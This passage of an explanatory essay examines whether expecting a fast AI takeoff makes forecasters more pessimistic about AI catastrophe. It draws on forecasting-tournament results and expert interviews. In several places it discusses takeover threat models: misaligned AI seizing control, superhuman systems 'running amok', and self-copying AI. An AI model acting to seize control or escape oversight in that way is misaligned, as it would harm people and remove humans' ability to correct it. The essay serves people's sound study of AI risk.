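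Extra thought could also reverse an answer. One question was what participants would think if AIs killed people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. In quick forecasts, the median concerned participant's estimate rose to 37% if this happened. After about an hour's thought on a version of the same question, it fell to 17%. Rosenberg and colleagues also believe that most participants were considering what kind of world an event would happen in, rather than isolating the event's effect. Like the expert panel's estimates for rapid progress, the participants' answers may therefore reflect a changed view of intelligence as well as the effect of having less time.

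Rosenberg and colleagues think some of the disagreement goes beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants were more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. Either attitude could influence both takeoff expectations and alignment pessimism. For example, a person who assumes slow change will doubt both a sudden takeoff and a rapid extinction, without inferring one from the other.

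One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* questioned whether the disagreement reflected a general difference in worldview, since the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory. If that's right, expecting a catastrophe may lead people to rely on theory, rather than the other way around.

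For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people who already shared its views would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, though group loyalty could also explain the result. The five researchers include both Christiano and Soares, who disagree sharply about takeoff, so the concerned participants weren't relying only on people from one side of that debate.

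### Later follow-ups

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the study, appeared in *Risk Analysis*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. This gives neither group a good reason to defer to the other. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it hopes to learn more from questions that end in 2030, including whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term existential risks.

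The institute's expert panel could provide better evidence, because the institute questions the same people repeatedly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it describes returning to a question about AI's overall impact on society that the panel first answered in summer 2025. If it did the same with questions about takeoff and catastrophe, researchers could check whether people who changed one answer also changed the other.

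### What individuals say about both beliefs

Two participants in the adversarial collaboration gave directly comparable figures. Rosenberg and colleagues call them Pascal, from the concerned group, and Ash, a sceptic. Both answered the question about an AI that writes and deploys better AI software on its own by 2030.

| | Probability of this | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if not | Overall estimate |
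|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | 75% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Ash | 10% | 0.12% | 0.098% | 0.1% |

If Pascal adopted Ash's 10% probability that AI will soon improve itself, Pascal's catastrophe estimate would fall from 9% to 6.4%, which is still 64 times Ash's. If Ash adopted Pascal's 75%, Ash's estimate would rise to only 0.11%. Their strong disagreement about self-improvement explains less than a third of the gap between their catastrophe estimates.

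Pascal is also hard to place in either camp. Pascal thinks self-improving AI is likely to arrive soon, but puts the risk of catastrophe at 9%, well below the median for the concerned group. If a catastrophe happens, Pascal expects AI first to push economic growth to 15% a year, then to more than 100% one to ten years later, and to become capable of causing the catastrophe one to ten years after that. At the longer end, this would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

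Teshi, another concerned participant, put the chance of extinction at around 60% and thought that AI far better than human experts would follow soon after human-level AI. But Teshi explained the high estimate without mentioning speed. Teshi expected AI to determine the planet's future once it is much more capable than people, much as humans rather than other mammals do now. That reason would apply equally if the change took fifty years, so it is slight evidence against Teshi's takeoff beliefs directly causing the high estimate.

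Xander's answers, by contrast, include a clear case of faster AI progress making someone more worried. Xander started from 35% and added 10 points "for shorter timelines" if evaluators found the dangerous abilities METR looks for by 2030. But Xander would go down to about 25% after a year of growth above 15%, because superintelligence would almost certainly have arrived by then without killing everyone.

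One argument that takeoff beliefs could directly affect catastrophe estimates came from Stella, a concerned participant whom the researchers had asked for the sceptics' best points. If progress is very continuous, Stella wrote, "it is not obvious that misaligned AI would lead to an existential catastrophe". Most takeover stories assume an AI much smarter than all other agents, including other AIs. If progress were smooth, many AIs would have nearly equal ability, and some would have an interest in stopping any one of them from seizing control. Stella didn't say how much this argument had eased their own concern.

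*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought a hard takeoff was likely, in which AI that does AI research leads to superintelligence within months, days or even hours. One thought this was unlikely. Seven at least partly accepted the standard story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two rejected it. The interviewer didn't raise every subject with everyone and found nobody from MIRI who was available, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often the two beliefs go together.

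One of the 17, the AI researcher David Krueger, gave views on both. He found it highly plausible that less than a month would separate a world in which "the status quo is being preserved" from one with "superhuman AI systems running amok". One reason he gave was that geopolitical tensions might lead people to abandon safeguards. He also said that the fundamental problem was people's failure to coordinate globally, which he compared to the slow response to climate change. Poor coordination could therefore underlie both of his views, since in his account it makes both a sudden transition and a bad outcome more likely. The transition he describes also ends with AI out of control, so accepting his description of a fast transition already means accepting much of the disaster.

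Adam Gleave, another interviewee, argued that even an AI about as capable as himself could pose a serious risk if it could copy itself and run cheaply. His argument applies before AI far exceeds human ability, so someone who completely stopped expecting a sudden jump in capabilities would still have this reason to worry.

People who hold only one of the two beliefs are easier to find. Christiano is seriously worried but doesn't expect a jump. MacAskill seems to expect fast progress and low risk, but he suspects that his colleagues are more worried because they expect even faster progress. His case therefore supports the view that expecting faster progress directly increases worry.

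Almost none of these people describe changing their minds about takeoff. OpenAI did, but it is a company, and its statement gives no probability of catastrophe. Yudkowsky has changed his argument but still expects a sudden takeoff, so we can't learn from his history what he would think of the risk if he stopped expecting one.
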